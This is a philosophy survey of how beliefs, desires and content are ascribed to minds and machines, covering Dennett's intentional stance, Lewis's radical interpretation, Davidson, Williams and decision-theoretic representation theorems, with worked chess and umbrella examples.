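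That would be a serious problem for the reduction, but his argument isn't decisive. A desire might lack the causal requirement because it is a simpler state rather than a faded one, and an intention might be a desire with something added, as Sinhababu thinks.

Searle also needs to explain how words and pictures can be about things. Owen's shopping list is about milk and bandages, though it has no mind. Its intentionality is *derived*, because it depends on the people who write and read the list. Owen's desire for milk has *original* intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpreting it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Searle grounds the derived intentionality of language in the more basic intentionality of the mind and brain. The distinction also helps Brentano's thesis, because a book isn't a counterexample if the thesis is that only minds have original intentionality.

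Other philosophers hope to find original intentionality in simpler causal patterns that don't involve minds, such as the one by which smoke means fire. Jerry Fodor summed up this hope by saying that "if aboutness is real, it must really be something else". The main difficulty is explaining error. Suppose seeing a cow usually causes a certain state in Owen, but on dark nights seeing a horse sometimes causes it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents something that is either a cow or a horse, and Owen can never mistake a horse for a cow. Searle avoids this problem because he doesn't try to reduce intentionality to something else, but that doesn't explain why Owen's state is about cows.

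### Aboutness from consciousness

Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue in *The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality* (2002) that conscious experience has intentionality because of how it feels, a view called *phenomenal intentionality*. An experience as of a picture hanging crooked already presents a crooked picture, so it has accuracy conditions without the person needing any further connection with pictures. A brain in a vat whose experience felt exactly the same would be mistaken, because there would be no picture, but its experience would have the same accuracy conditions.

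Horgan and Tienson explain content by feeling, the reverse of what strong intentionalists do. Their view implies that Ines's experience in the Inverted Earth case always has the same content in one important sense, because the sky always looks the same to her. They can allow that what her words refer to also depends on where she lives. Angela Mendelovici's *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018) adds an argument against causal theories. Experiences of blue respond to a complicated way of reflecting light, but nothing that complicated appears to Ines when she looks at the sky and seems to see just blue. A theory that identifies the content of her experience with what it responds to therefore gets that content wrong.

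Thoughts are harder to explain this way than colours. Thinking that 17 is prime may feel no different from thinking that 19 is, apart from the words that go through one's head. Horgan and Tienson answer with ambiguous sentences, such as "Visiting relatives can be boring". The words sound the same, but the experience changes when one switches from thinking of going to see relatives to thinking of relatives who come to stay. Sceptics can reply that the change is in the mental pictures, perhaps from a train to a crowded sofa. Even if the example works, it shows only that understanding can affect how an experience feels, but the theory needs the feeling to determine what the thought is about.

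Most beliefs aren't conscious at any given moment, either. Owen believes that Paris is in France even while he is thinking only about his ankle. In *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011), Kriegel replies that unconscious states have only derived intentionality, which they get from being interpretable in a certain way. Mendelovici also thinks that such standing beliefs have derived contents, but she derives them from the person's readiness to ascribe those contents to himself. Voltolini, who thinks that consciousness is the mark of the mental, accepts that states that could never become conscious merely carry information.

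These replies are a problem for anyone who wants to start from belief and desire. Clara's desire to keep her word is supposed to last all night and explain why she gets up, although she is conscious of it for only a few minutes. If the desire's content is derived, a state that the belief-desire programme treats as basic depends on something more basic.

Mendelovici's account of moods is more promising. In *Intentionalism about Moods* (2013), she proposes that a mood represents a property without attributing it to anything. When Ana is afraid of a spider, the spider seems frightening. When she is anxious about nothing in particular, she experiences the same sort of frighteningness, but it doesn't seem to belong to the world or to anything else. This fits what people say about anxiety better than Crane's account does, and it doesn't raise Voltolini's question about being depressed by a world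 that doesn't exist.

If moods represent properties that belong to nothing, it is hard to say when a mood is accurate. There is no instance of the property to represent correctly, so moods may always be mistaken. It is odd to say this of cheerfulness, though it might be reassuring to think it of anxiety.

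## The chess-playing computer

A chess-playing computer presumably has no moods or pains, but people who play against one say that it wants their queen or has seen a threat. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* uses such a computer as its main example. Its opponent can work out what it believes and wants by asking which move would be best, without examining its internal workings.

### Three ways to predict a move

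Lena is playing chess against a computer and has just attacked its queen with a pawn. She could try to predict the computer's reply in three ways.

From the *physical stance*, she would apply the laws of physics to the machine's circuits. She would need to know the electrical state of every component and trace the effects of her keystroke until a move appeared on the screen. This would work in principle, but the calculation would be too long to be practical. The physical stance is more useful for breakdowns. For example, anyone can predict that the computer won't reply if it isn't plugged in.

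From the *design stance*, she would assume that each part works as designed. Suppose she has read the program and knows that it looks three moves ahead, counts nine points for a queen and one for a pawn, and picks the move with the best total. With enough patience, she could work out the computer's reply on paper without knowing what its chips were made of.

From the *intentional stance*, she assumes that the machine will make the most rational move. She takes it to be trying to win and to have the information that her pawn attacks its queen, so she expects it to move the queen. This takes her about a second. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to use the intentional stance.

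The third way is also the riskiest. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks. An intentional-stance prediction can also fail because the program is badly designed, because Lena is wrong about its goals or information, because no single move is best, or because she isn't good enough to find the best one. The last problem is now the most common, since the best programs play far better than any human. Lena will often guess the wrong move in a complicated position, but she can still predict with great confidence that the machine will win.

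### What a good player would believe

To predict the queen's move, Lena needed to know the machine's goals, the rules of chess and what information the machine had about the board. Dennett thinks it is "a small step" to call the information beliefs and the goals desires. The machine must already be able to use the information. A sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English has, in one sense, a lot of information that he can't act on.

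Lena credits the machine with a belief about the pawn because the pawn is there and a competent player would have noticed it. She credits it with wanting to keep its queen because losing the queen would make it harder to win. She has no separate evidence of what it believes and wants. Rationality comes first in the sense that she assumes the machine is rational and works out its beliefs and desires from that assumption.

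Lena assumed that the machine was reasonable as well as coherent. Coherence alone wouldn't have been enough, because a machine that wanted to lose could coherently leave its queen where it was. Dennett makes the same assumption about animals on an imaginary planet. If natural selection has shaped them, we can work out what they need and what endangers them, and credit them with the beliefs and desires that would keep them alive.

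This doesn't explain what makes the machine rational. Dennett says that a theory that ascribes beliefs, signals or commands takes out a *loan of intelligence*, because it assumes that something in the system understands them. The theorist has to repay the loan by describing a mechanism that does the same work without understanding anything. Programmers do this when they turn a task such as "consider the most promising moves" into steps that a circuit can carry out.

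### The thermostat and the princess

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) ascribes beliefs to a thermostat, which is much simpler than a chess-playing computer. The thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves it as it is. McCarthy allows it only three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also gives it one goal, that the room should be OK.

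He admits that nobody needs to ascribe these beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he does so partly to provoke. But thermostats measure temperature in many ways, and describing their beliefs and goal is a convenient way to say what they have in common. This vocabulary also helped when his own house overheated upstairs. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken; a third controller had been *trying* to shut off the hot water and couldn't, because a valve had stuck.

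McCarthy gives criteria for ascribing beliefs, so that we can ascribe them to a thermostat without ascribing them to everything. Besides leading to somewhat rational behaviour, the beliefs should be fairly consistent, change sensibly as information comes in, and fit the changes inside the machine. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than we need, which rules out stones. He adds that complexity isn't the test, since a car is more complex than a thermostat but it is hard to say what a car believes.

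Allen Newell (1982), another founder of artificial intelligence, relies on rationality alone. According to his *principle of rationality*, an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. He then defines knowledge as whatever we can ascribe to an agent that lets us compute its behaviour from this principle.

Newell uses "selects" to mean only that the action stays on a list of candidates. If two actions would both reach the goal, the agent selects both. Nadia's two equally good roads would both be on her list, so the principle wouldn't explain why she planned for the shore road. Goals can also conflict. Newell's example is Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a princess knows that one door hides a tiger and the other a beautiful rival, and signals to her lover which one to open. We could know everything she knows and wants and still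 be unable to say which door she chose. Newell accepts that his theory is "radically incomplete" in this way. To explain the rest of what an agent does, we have to look at its program, or whatever serves as one.

He nevertheless insists that knowledge is a real level of a computer, like its circuits and its program, and "not just a point of view". Dennett is more cautious in his 1971 paper, where he counts something as an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it.

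### The jumping circle

People *can* use the intentional stance on one another, but that doesn't show that they do. Some of the best-known evidence that they do comes from infants. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed infants a small circle that repeatedly approached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle. Once the infants were used to this, the experimenters removed the rectangle. The small circle then either jumped as before, over nothing, or went straight to the large circle.

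The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and the straight path was new. Since infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, they had apparently expected the circle to take the shortest path. A control group had first seen the circle jump when the rectangle wasn't in its way. These infants showed no such difference, so the first group didn't look longer simply because infants find jumps more interesting than straight lines.

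Despite the title of the study, the infants may not have ascribed any beliefs or desires. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, argue that an infant needs to consider only the movement, the place where it ends and the obstacles in between, all of which she can take from her own view of the scene. She explains the movement by where it ends if the movement is the most justifiable way to get there in the circumstances. They compare two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road, "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side", of which only the second mentions the chicken's mind.

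According to Csibra and Gergely, children start to need to ascribe beliefs and desires when this simpler method fails. If a man looks for biscuits in an empty cupboard, his search makes sense only given where he *thinks* they are. Ascribing a false belief to him lets the child keep treating him as rational. They compare this to the invention of imaginary numbers, which let mathematicians take the square root of any real number.

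If Csibra and Gergely are right, children assume rationality before they ascribe beliefs and desires, which would suit the rationality-first approach very well. But they concede that their evidence doesn't rule out that the infants ascribed a desire to the circle. They predicted that autistic children, who often find it hard to ascribe false beliefs, would still understand goals. Later studies have mostly found that autistic people understand other people's basic goals, which fits the prediction but doesn't prove the account.

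Later work also revised accounts of when this ability begins and what it covers. Csibra and Gergely report the same pattern at nine months, and in a version without cues that the circle was alive. *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* (Király, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2003) describes a dispute about whether infants of six to nine months ascribe goals only to familiar actions, such as grasping, or to unfamiliar ones too. Experience seems to matter, since Skerry, Carey and Spelke found in 2013 that three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things properly, expected efficient reaching after practising picking up toys with sticky mittens. In 2017 Liu and colleagues found that ten-month-olds who saw a character jump a higher wall for one goal than for another expected it to prefer the first. This suggests that infants can use the effort an action takes to judge how much someone values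 a goal.

### Walking past the Korean truck

Baker and colleagues (2017) expressed this kind of reasoning as a calculation and compared the results with adults' judgements. Participants watched animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking places for food trucks. In one animation, a Korean truck is in the nearer place and a building hides the farther one. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. The natural conclusion is that he was hoping for the Mexican truck, although it never appears in the animation.

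The researchers' model reaches such conclusions by *inverse planning*, which means reasoning backwards from what someone does to the beliefs and desires behind it:

$$P(\text{beliefs, desires}\mid\text{path})\propto P(\text{path}\mid\text{beliefs, desires})\;P(\text{beliefs, desires})$$

The last term is how likely those beliefs and desires were before the student moved. The term before it is how likely he was to take that path if he had them, which the model calculates by assuming that he plans efficiently.

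Suppose a Mexican lunch has a utility of 10 for him, a Korean one 6 and a Lebanese one 3, and that walking round the corner lowers his utility by 1 each way. If he stops at the Korean truck, he gets 6. If he walks on, he gets 9 if the Mexican truck is there, and 4 if it isn't and he comes back to the Korean one. Walking on is the better choice if his credence that the Mexican truck is there exceeds 0.4. But if a Mexican lunch has a utility of 20, a credence of 0.14 is enough. The same walk could therefore come from a moderate desire and a fairly confident belief, or from a stronger desire and a less confident belief. The model gives each explanation a probability rather than choosing one.

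The model's conclusions closely matched the participants' average ratings, more closely for desires than for beliefs. They also matched better than those of a simpler model in which the student always knew where the trucks were. This is good evidence that people expect others to act efficiently, but not that they carry out the model's calculation, because a rule of thumb might give similar answers in such simple scenes.

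Efficient planning is also a lot to expect of real people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) replaced the ideal planner with one that plans a limited distance ahead and revises its plan as it goes. Their model can often infer a person's goal even when the person fails to achieve it. This seems to be an improvement, but it relies on an assumption about how people think, which belongs to what Dennett calls the design stance, as well as one about what would be rational.

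### A player who keeps blundering

Max, who plays at Lena's club, can explain a simple trap to beginners, but he loses his queen to it nearly every week. Stich objected in 1981 that Dennett's approach can't describe people who reason badly, as Max does, because it lets us ascribe only the beliefs that a rational person would have.

Dennett first advises looking for a different explanation. Perhaps Max didn't see the knight, or is letting his opponent win. If he was looking at the knight and is furious afterwards, neither explanation works, and we have to ask how his thinking goes wrong. Lena could ask the same about her computer. A program that looks only three moves ahead will take a pawn even if this loses it a rook on the fourth move. If Lena knows this, she can set a trap, and she is then predicting the program's moves from the design stance.

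Dennett thinks this is as it should be. The less rational someone's thinking is, the less useful it is to ask what he ought to believe, and when he contradicts himself there may be no coherent way to describe his beliefs. In Stich's example, a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents gives 11 cents change from a quarter instead of 13. Dennett replies that there may be no fact about exactly which false belief the boy had. He also doesn't want to lower the standard of rationality to fit people's mistakes. If the players in a weak club made three illegal moves per game without noticing, we wouldn't say that they were playing a kind of chess that allowed three illegal moves.

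That seems right about chess but too strict about belief. "Max believed his queen was safe" is a good description of his mistake, and it lets us predict that he will leave the queen where it is and be dismayed when he loses it. In *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, Cameron (2013) adapts Christopher Cherniak's idea of *minimal rationality* to allow for ordinary human limitations and errors, and Max easily meets such a standard.

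But a lower standard allows more interpretations. We would expect someone who wants to win and plays badly to lose a queen every week, but we would expect the same of someone who wants to lose and plays well. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that we can't use behaviour to tell these explanations apart unless we assume something about how the person goes wrong, and that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough. We assume that Max is much like us, so we don't seriously consider that he wants to lose and plays well. Lewis and Davidson also had to decide what an interpreter may assume about the person she is interpreting.

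Ana is a harder case for the intentional stance than Max. We can make sense of Max's mistake by ascribing one false belief to him, but Ana has no false belief about the spider. We can predict that she will jump when it moves only because we know she is afraid of spiders, not by asking what she ought to do. The intentional stance works better for chess than for fear because we explain a chess move by how it helps a player win.

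### Beliefs as patterns

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explains how beliefs can be real even though predictions based on them sometimes fail. A picture made of 900 dots in black and white stripes, with nine dots in the wrong colour, would take 900 bits to send dot by dot. Describing the stripes and then listing the nine exceptions would be much shorter, since the exceptions need about 10 bits each, or 90 in all. On Dennett's view, the stripes are a real pattern because this shorter description exists. If half the dots were wrong at random, listing the exceptions would take longer than sending the picture dot by dot, and there would be no stripes.

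A complete physical description of Lena's computer during one game would be enormous, while "It wants to win and has seen the threat to its queen" is very short and usually predicts what happens next. The computer's occasional blunders are like the nine dots. Someone who knew all the physics but never noticed this pattern would be missing something true about the machine. This brings Dennett closer to Newell, because the pattern exists whether or not anyone uses it.

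Dennett allows that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no fact about which was right. McCarthy thinks this will rarely happen. He compares interpreting behaviour to decoding a message, where two solutions almost never both work unless the message is very short.

Treating beliefs as patterns also makes it harder to see how they cause anything. Klempner (1997), in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*, contrasts Dennett with Fodor, who thinks that beliefs are something like sentences in the brain. A sentence stored in Mr Xi's brain could straightforwardly help to cause his walk to the fridge. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, and a bus's centre of gravity isn't one of its parts. Klempner largely agrees with Dennett about what beliefs are, but argues that they are still causes. Her view seems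 defensible, since a glass breaks partly because it is fragile, even though its fragility isn't one of its parts.

### A reply for every occasion

Block (1981) imagines a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible typed conversation that would fit into an hour. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. It would converse as well as its programmers could, but Block thinks it would be no more intelligent than a toaster. In his view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

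Chess provides a real example on a smaller scale. Programmers have built tables that give a perfect move for every position with seven or fewer pieces. If Lena's game reaches such a position, the machine can look up its move instead of calculating it. Her predictions from the intentional stance would work at least as well as before, provided she could find the best move herself.

Dennett seems committed to saying that such a machine has beliefs. Cameron quotes his 1987 claim that believing something is just being a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. One of Dennett's answers to Block is that the conversation machine couldn't exist. If a person has only 20 sensible things to say at each turn, and takes 30 turns in an hour, the table would need about 20³⁰ entries, or 10³⁹. Anything that can actually converse for an hour must therefore produce its replies in a way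 that needs less storage. This is a good reason to trust the intentional stance in practice, but it doesn't answer Block's question about what thinking is, since an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition.

A defender could also say that the thinking happened earlier. Block's programmers had to judge which replies were sensible, and the chess tables come from programs that worked backwards from checkmate. That explains why Lena's predictions succeed, and it lets us deny that the table believes anything. But a defender who says this concedes Block's main point, that the source of the behaviour matters as well as the behaviour. Cameron prefers to accept that Block's machine thinks, and argues that we shouldn't trust the intuition that it doesn't.

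Newell's account suggests a different reply, that Block's machine differs from a good chess player because its table is finite. There is no end to what the player might work out from a single position, such as whether the queen can take the pawn, or could if the bishop moved. A table of everything she knows would have to be infinite, so she has to work out what she needs as she goes along. Block's machine would run out of replies after an hour. But this is only a difference in length, since Block could imagine a table covering eighty years of conversation, too long for anyone to reach the end.

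## Deriving Karl's mind from physical facts

Lena could take her chess computer's goal for granted because its programmers built it to win. Nobody built Karl for a purpose, and under the rules of Lewis's thought experiment we can't assume anything about what he believes or wants. All we have is a complete physical description of him, which covers how he moves, the light and sound he absorbs, the masses and charges of his particles, his whole physical history, and what would have happened to him in other physical circumstances.

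Lewis wants to derive Karl's beliefs and desires from these physical facts, both as we would express them and as Karl would, along with the meanings of Karl's sentences. He asks how the physical facts *determine* these things, not how anyone could find them out. He imagines someone who knows all the physical facts only to make the question vivid. He presupposes that two Karls who were exactly alike physically couldn't differ in what they believed, wanted or meant.

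### Charity and rationalization

To get from physical facts about Karl to his mental states, Lewis relies on what he calls our general theory of persons. This is a collection of platitudes about how beliefs, desires and meanings relate to each other, to perception and to behaviour. He draws six principles from it, two of which do the most to determine what Karl believes and desires.

According to the *rationalization principle*, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Here, "what he does" means raw bodily movement. It is a physical fact that Karl's fingers move along a certain path, but not that he is signing a cheque, because signing involves an intention. The movement he makes should have the highest expected utility of those open to him, given the credences and utilities we ascribe to him.

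According to the *principle of charity*, Karl should believe and desire what he ought to. Lewis admits that we have to judge this by our own standards, since standards we reject would be no better. His version of the principle allows for the life Karl has led, including evidence that would have misled us too, whereas a cruder version would simply give Karl our opinions. There should be a single way of learning from evidence that would lead us to roughly our beliefs given our evidence, and Karl to roughly his given his own. Similarly, a single set of basic values should lead to roughly our desires given our beliefs, and to roughly Karl's given his. The match need only be rough, because Karl's upbringing may have taught him to beware of hasty generalisations, or to like raw eel.

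Lewis favours applying the principles in this order:

1. Apply rationalization and charity together to Karl's behaviour and his history of evidence, and so work out all his beliefs and desires. At this step his speech is just more behaviour.
2. Use those beliefs and desires to work out what his sentences mean. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want not to utter it unless there is a lion, and should believe that other speakers want the same. This is the *principle of truthfulness*. The *principle of generativity* adds that a finite and preferably simple set of rules should yield the meanings.
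3. Translate. By the *triangle principle*, Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

The sixth principle, *manifestation*, requires that Karl's beliefs usually show in what he is disposed to say. Lewis thinks it follows from the others.

Lewis contrasts this order with one he bases on Davidson's work. An interpreter following Davidson would first apply charity tentatively, then use Karl's speech to settle his beliefs and meanings together, and only afterwards apply rationalization to his desires. Lewis objects that this neglects nonverbal behaviour as evidence of people's beliefs. A walker who silently packs an umbrella still gives us evidence that she thinks it may rain.

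If no interpretation of Karl satisfies every principle perfectly, and several imperfect ones are equally good, Lewis accepts that there is no fact about which is right. He suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. But he refuses to accept that two different interpretations of Karl's beliefs and desires could both be perfect. If someone proved otherwise, he would conclude that we had overlooked a principle. This makes his view hard to refute, and much of the later debate is about what that principle might be.

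### Labels for inner states

In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) argues that the 1974 paper has misled many readers about Lewis's theory, which Lewis developed over two decades of articles and letters. Elliott points out that Lewis never says the correct interpretation of Karl is the one that makes him as rational as possible, though he is commonly read that way. Lewis thought that, according to common sense, people have a modicum of rationality but can be expected to fall short of the ideal. An interpretation can therefore be wrong because it makes someone too rational. For example, if Max keeps losing his queen to the same trap, an interpretation that treats every loss as a deliberate sacrifice is worse because it makes him too rational.

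Lewis also had an unusual view of content, which Elliott explains by comparison with temperature. We label temperatures with numbers because the relations between the numbers mirror the relations between the temperatures, but a warm room doesn't represent the number 20. Lewis thought that contents are also labels, which we use to keep track of the causes and effects of people's inner states. If one state tends to send people towards the coffee more than another does, then, other things being equal, we label it with a higher utility for having coffee. On this view, we say that Karl's state is about coffee because of where it tends to send people, and its being about coffee doesn't explain why it sends him to the kitchen. Fodor held the reverse, that a sentence stored in the brain does what it does partly because of what it represents.

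These labels differ from ordinary reports of belief. Suppose Karl sees Bernard sneaking through the shadows but can't make out who it is. We may truly say that Karl believes Bernard is sneaking about. But to predict what Karl will do, we need the label "the person in front of me is sneaking about", since he won't call out Bernard's name.

In his later work, Lewis divided the principles differently. *Principles of fit* require a state's label to match its causes and effects. For example, a state labelled an intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up. *Principles of humanity* settle the choice between labellings that fit equally well, by favouring contents that a person could intelligibly believe or want. It isn't intelligible to want a saucer of mud for its own sake.

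Fit depends on what people would do as well as on what they do. In Elliott's example, Karl may be afraid of clowns even if he never sees one, because he would run away if he did. Elliott thinks critics miss this when they treat charity and rationalization as separate tests, one considering only Karl's actual evidence and the other only his actual behaviour. Neither test covers how Karl would have behaved if his evidence had been different.

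Lewis (1983) made a further correction in *Philosophical Papers*, saying that the right labelling is the one that works best for Karl's *kind*, not for Karl alone. He compares a mass-produced pocket calculator in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. Suppose a defect in one calculator stops this state from having its usual effects. Lewis thinks that when the faulty calculator is in that state, the number is still in its register, because that is what the state is in calculators of that model. In the same way, Karl might believe himself a fool although nothing in his behaviour suggests it, if he is in the state that typically plays the role of that belief in other people. A drawback is that what Karl believes then depends slightly on what goes on in other people's heads. Lewis accepted this because he wanted to allow for exceptions while keeping causal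 roles.

### Davidson and the ideal interpreter

Lewis's theory resembles *interpretationism*, the view that to believe something is to be correctly interpretable as believing it. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne defines a version on which what someone believes must match what an ideal interpreter would judge that he believes. He compares it to the view that an act is good if and only if an impartial observer would judge it good. Byrne attributes the view to Dennett and Davidson but not to Lewis. Dennett's ideal interpreter uses our everyday methods and never misapplies them, while Davidson's starts from scratch, like a scientist in an unfamiliar land.

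A theory that needs an interpreter can't explain belief in other terms, because the interpreter has beliefs too. Lewis imagines someone who knows the physical facts, but she is only a device for presenting the problem, and he could drop her. He also took beliefs to be inner states that cause behaviour, and he regarded it as a kind of behaviourism to say that beliefs are simply whatever makes best sense of behaviour.

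Davidson and Lewis agree that rationality is *constitutive* of belief and desire, meaning that nothing could have beliefs and desires without being largely rational. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, explains why one might think so. To believe that there is a gun in the desk drawer, a person must also believe that guns fire bullets, that drawers open, and much else. As we imagine someone's supposed beliefs becoming less coherent, we become less sure that they are beliefs.

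This doesn't require people to reason well all the time. In one experiment, psychologists show students four cards marked E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They ask which cards to turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on its back. The answer is E and 4, but many students choose E and 5. Ludwig replies that the psychologists can identify this as a mistake only because they assume that the students understood the question, wanted to answer it, and chose cards for that purpose. The students were rational in these respects.

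In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson concluded that no strict laws connect mental states with physical ones. When we learn more about Karl, we may revise what we said he believed so that he makes better sense overall as a thinker, but physicists have no such reason to revise their description of an electron. If a strict law linked a certain brain state to the belief that it will rain, we would have to ascribe that belief to anyone in that state, however badly it fitted everything else he thought and did. Davidson still held that each particular mental event is a physical event, and denied only that we can reduce the mental to physical laws.

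Lewis draws the opposite conclusion from the same starting point. He thinks the standards of rationality describe a causal role that a brain state can fill. He doesn't need a strict law, because a state that typically plays the role of a belief about rain can occur in someone whose other thoughts don't fit it, as with the faulty calculator. Standards of coherence don't prevent reduction by themselves, either. If a kettle is hotter than a bath and the bath is hotter than a pond, the kettle must be hotter than the pond, yet physicists have explained temperature by the motion of molecules. Davidson's followers can answer that nobody could write down everything that goes into making sense of a person, and Lewis never finished his own list.

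### Reasonable as well as coherent

Robert Williams revived Lewis's project in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). According to Buchanan and Dogramaci, in *Representation and Rationality*, Williams holds that Karl's beliefs and desires are the ones that make him most rational, given his evidence and his dispositions to act. Elliott thinks Lewis didn't hold this maximising view. Williams means substantive rationality, which requires Karl to respond to his reasons as well as be coherent.

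In earlier work, Williams had shown why coherence isn't enough. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, describe his example of a "bubble" interpretation, on which a person has almost no credence in anything beyond her immediate surroundings and doesn't care about it. On this interpretation, Clara, on her way to help her neighbour, cares only about how the wheel turns in her hands and how the next stretch of road goes by. Each of her movements could be coherent on this interpretation, but Williams can reject it because it would be unreasonable of her, given everything she has seen in her life, to doubt that there is a town beyond the windscreen.

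He also holds that rationality includes some moral requirements, so an interpretation is worse if it gives Karl wicked desires. This addition is more doubtful. If a man poisons his aunt for her money, these requirements favor an interpretation on which he thought the arsenic was sugar. His evidence may rule that out, since he bought the arsenic himself. But where his evidence is less clear, we would be giving him the benefit of the doubt because of what we think is right, which seems a poor guide to what he wants.

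Unlike Lewis, Williams settles some facts before he begins interpreting. He explains Karl's evidence in terms of what Karl's senses have the function of tracking, and he also needs a prior account of Karl's options. Elliott thinks settling the options first is a mistake. Williams imagines an *option-fatalist*, who is always certain that the only thing she can do is what she then does. Her behaviour always maximises expected utility because she has no other option to compare it with. Elliott rejects this interpretation of a person, arguing that nobody who has lived an ordinary life would have such a belief. This reply requires us to work out people's options and beliefs together.

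### The umbrella again

The walker who took her umbrella had a credence of 0.3 in rain. Suppose we raise that credence to 0.6 and multiply all her utilities in rain by 0.5 and all those in dry weather by 1.75.

| | Rain | No rain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Credence in rain 0.3** | | | |
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| **Credence in rain 0.6** | | | |
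| Take the umbrella | 4 | 14 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 14 = 8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 17.5 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 17.5 = 7 |

The expected utilities haven't changed, and they wouldn't change for any other act that doesn't affect the weather, such as wearing a raincoat, because 0.6 × 0.5 is 0.3 and 0.4 × 1.75 is 0.7. So we can't tell from such choices alone whether she thinks rain is fairly unlikely, or thinks it's likely and cares less about what happens to her in it.

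Giving her new evidence about the weather and watching what she does wouldn't tell us which interpretation is right. Suppose she hears a forecast of rain from a station that forecasts it on 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones. Her credence in rain rises from 0.3 to about 0.63 on the first interpretation, and from 0.6 to about 0.86 on the second. Taking the umbrella is now worth 8 on the first and about 5.4 on the second, while leaving it is worth about 3.7 on the first and 2.5 on the second. The ratio between taking it and leaving it is the same on both interpretations, so both still predict that she takes it. The same is true of any other evidence about the weather, as long as she updates on it in the same way. Elliott is right that Lewis considers what people would do with different evidence, but that doesn't help us choose between the interpretations in this case.

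Offering her a choice that affects which weather she meets would help us decide between the two interpretations. Suppose she already has her umbrella and we offer her the same walk in a drier valley. On the first interpretation she won't care, since she gets 8 whether or not it rains. On the second she will prefer the drier valley, because she gets 14 if it stays dry and only 4 if it rains. Charity also helps, because it favours reasonable beliefs, and if every forecast she has read put the chance of rain at 30 per cent, the reasonable credence is 0.3. Charity doesn't rule out the desires in the lower half of the table, though, since anyone who enjoys dry weather could have them. If her evidence made both credences reasonable, we would need another way to choose between the interpretations.

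### Reading beliefs off preferences

Decision theorists have proved *representation theorems*, which show that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, we can represent her as maximising expected utility with some set of credences and utilities. An interpreter might hope to work out someone's preferences from her choices, and then use a theorem to work out her beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem makes this possible, because each one allows more than one interpretation, sets conditions that real people don't meet, or requires information that isn't in the physical description.

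Richard Jeffrey's theory leaves the interpretation open. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine that Karla considers two propositions. One is that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career. The other is that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. The numbers below are invented. Any proposition she is certain of has a utility of 0.

| | Credence | Utility | Rescaled credence | Rescaled utility |
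|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow in London and success | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Snow in Copenhagen and success | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.2 |

Before rescaling, Karla thinks the Copenhagen proposition more likely, and afterwards she thinks the London one more likely. Her preferences are the same throughout. The rule for rescaling any proposition *A* is:

$$P'(A)=P(A)\,\big(1+U(A)\big),\qquad U'(A)=\frac{U(A)}{1+U(A)}$$

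The rule works as long as nothing has a utility of −1 or less for her. The new credences still add up to 1, because in Jeffrey's theory the average utility of all the possibilities is 0. The new utilities keep the same order as the old ones, because $U/(1+U)$ rises whenever $U$ does. Multiplying credence by utility gives the same result before and after, 0.4 for London and 0.125 for Copenhagen. Preferences determine these products but not the credences and utilities that go into them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that one could recover a single ranking of Karla's beliefs if there were no limit to how good things could be for her, but they doubt that people's preferences are like that.

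Leonard Savage's theorem does single out one set of credences, but it requires preferences between acts that nobody could perform, including some that have the same result whatever happens. Mathematicians have since shown that two such acts are enough, but nobody could perform those two either. If Karla thinks that a meteorite might wipe out humanity, she has to consider an act whose result is the same whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years.

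James Joyce solves the problem by adding facts about which propositions Karla is more confident of, but these are among the facts we were trying to derive. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, Karla might prefer learning that there will be white wine if there is chicken for dinner to learning that there will be beer if there is beef. We can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but no choice of meals would show which *conditional* she prefers.

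Elliott replies that Lewis never depended on these theorems. Lewis didn't claim that preferences determine beliefs and desires without help from evidence and humanity, or even that choices reveal preferences. Suppose Karl is cycling along a path when another cyclist comes towards him in the wrong lane. Karl would most like to change lanes, but he would rather continue and let the other cyclist go round him than stop. If he tried to change lanes and found that he couldn't, he might suspect that the other cyclist couldn't either, and stop. Learning about his options changed his beliefs, so this choice doesn't show what he preferred before.

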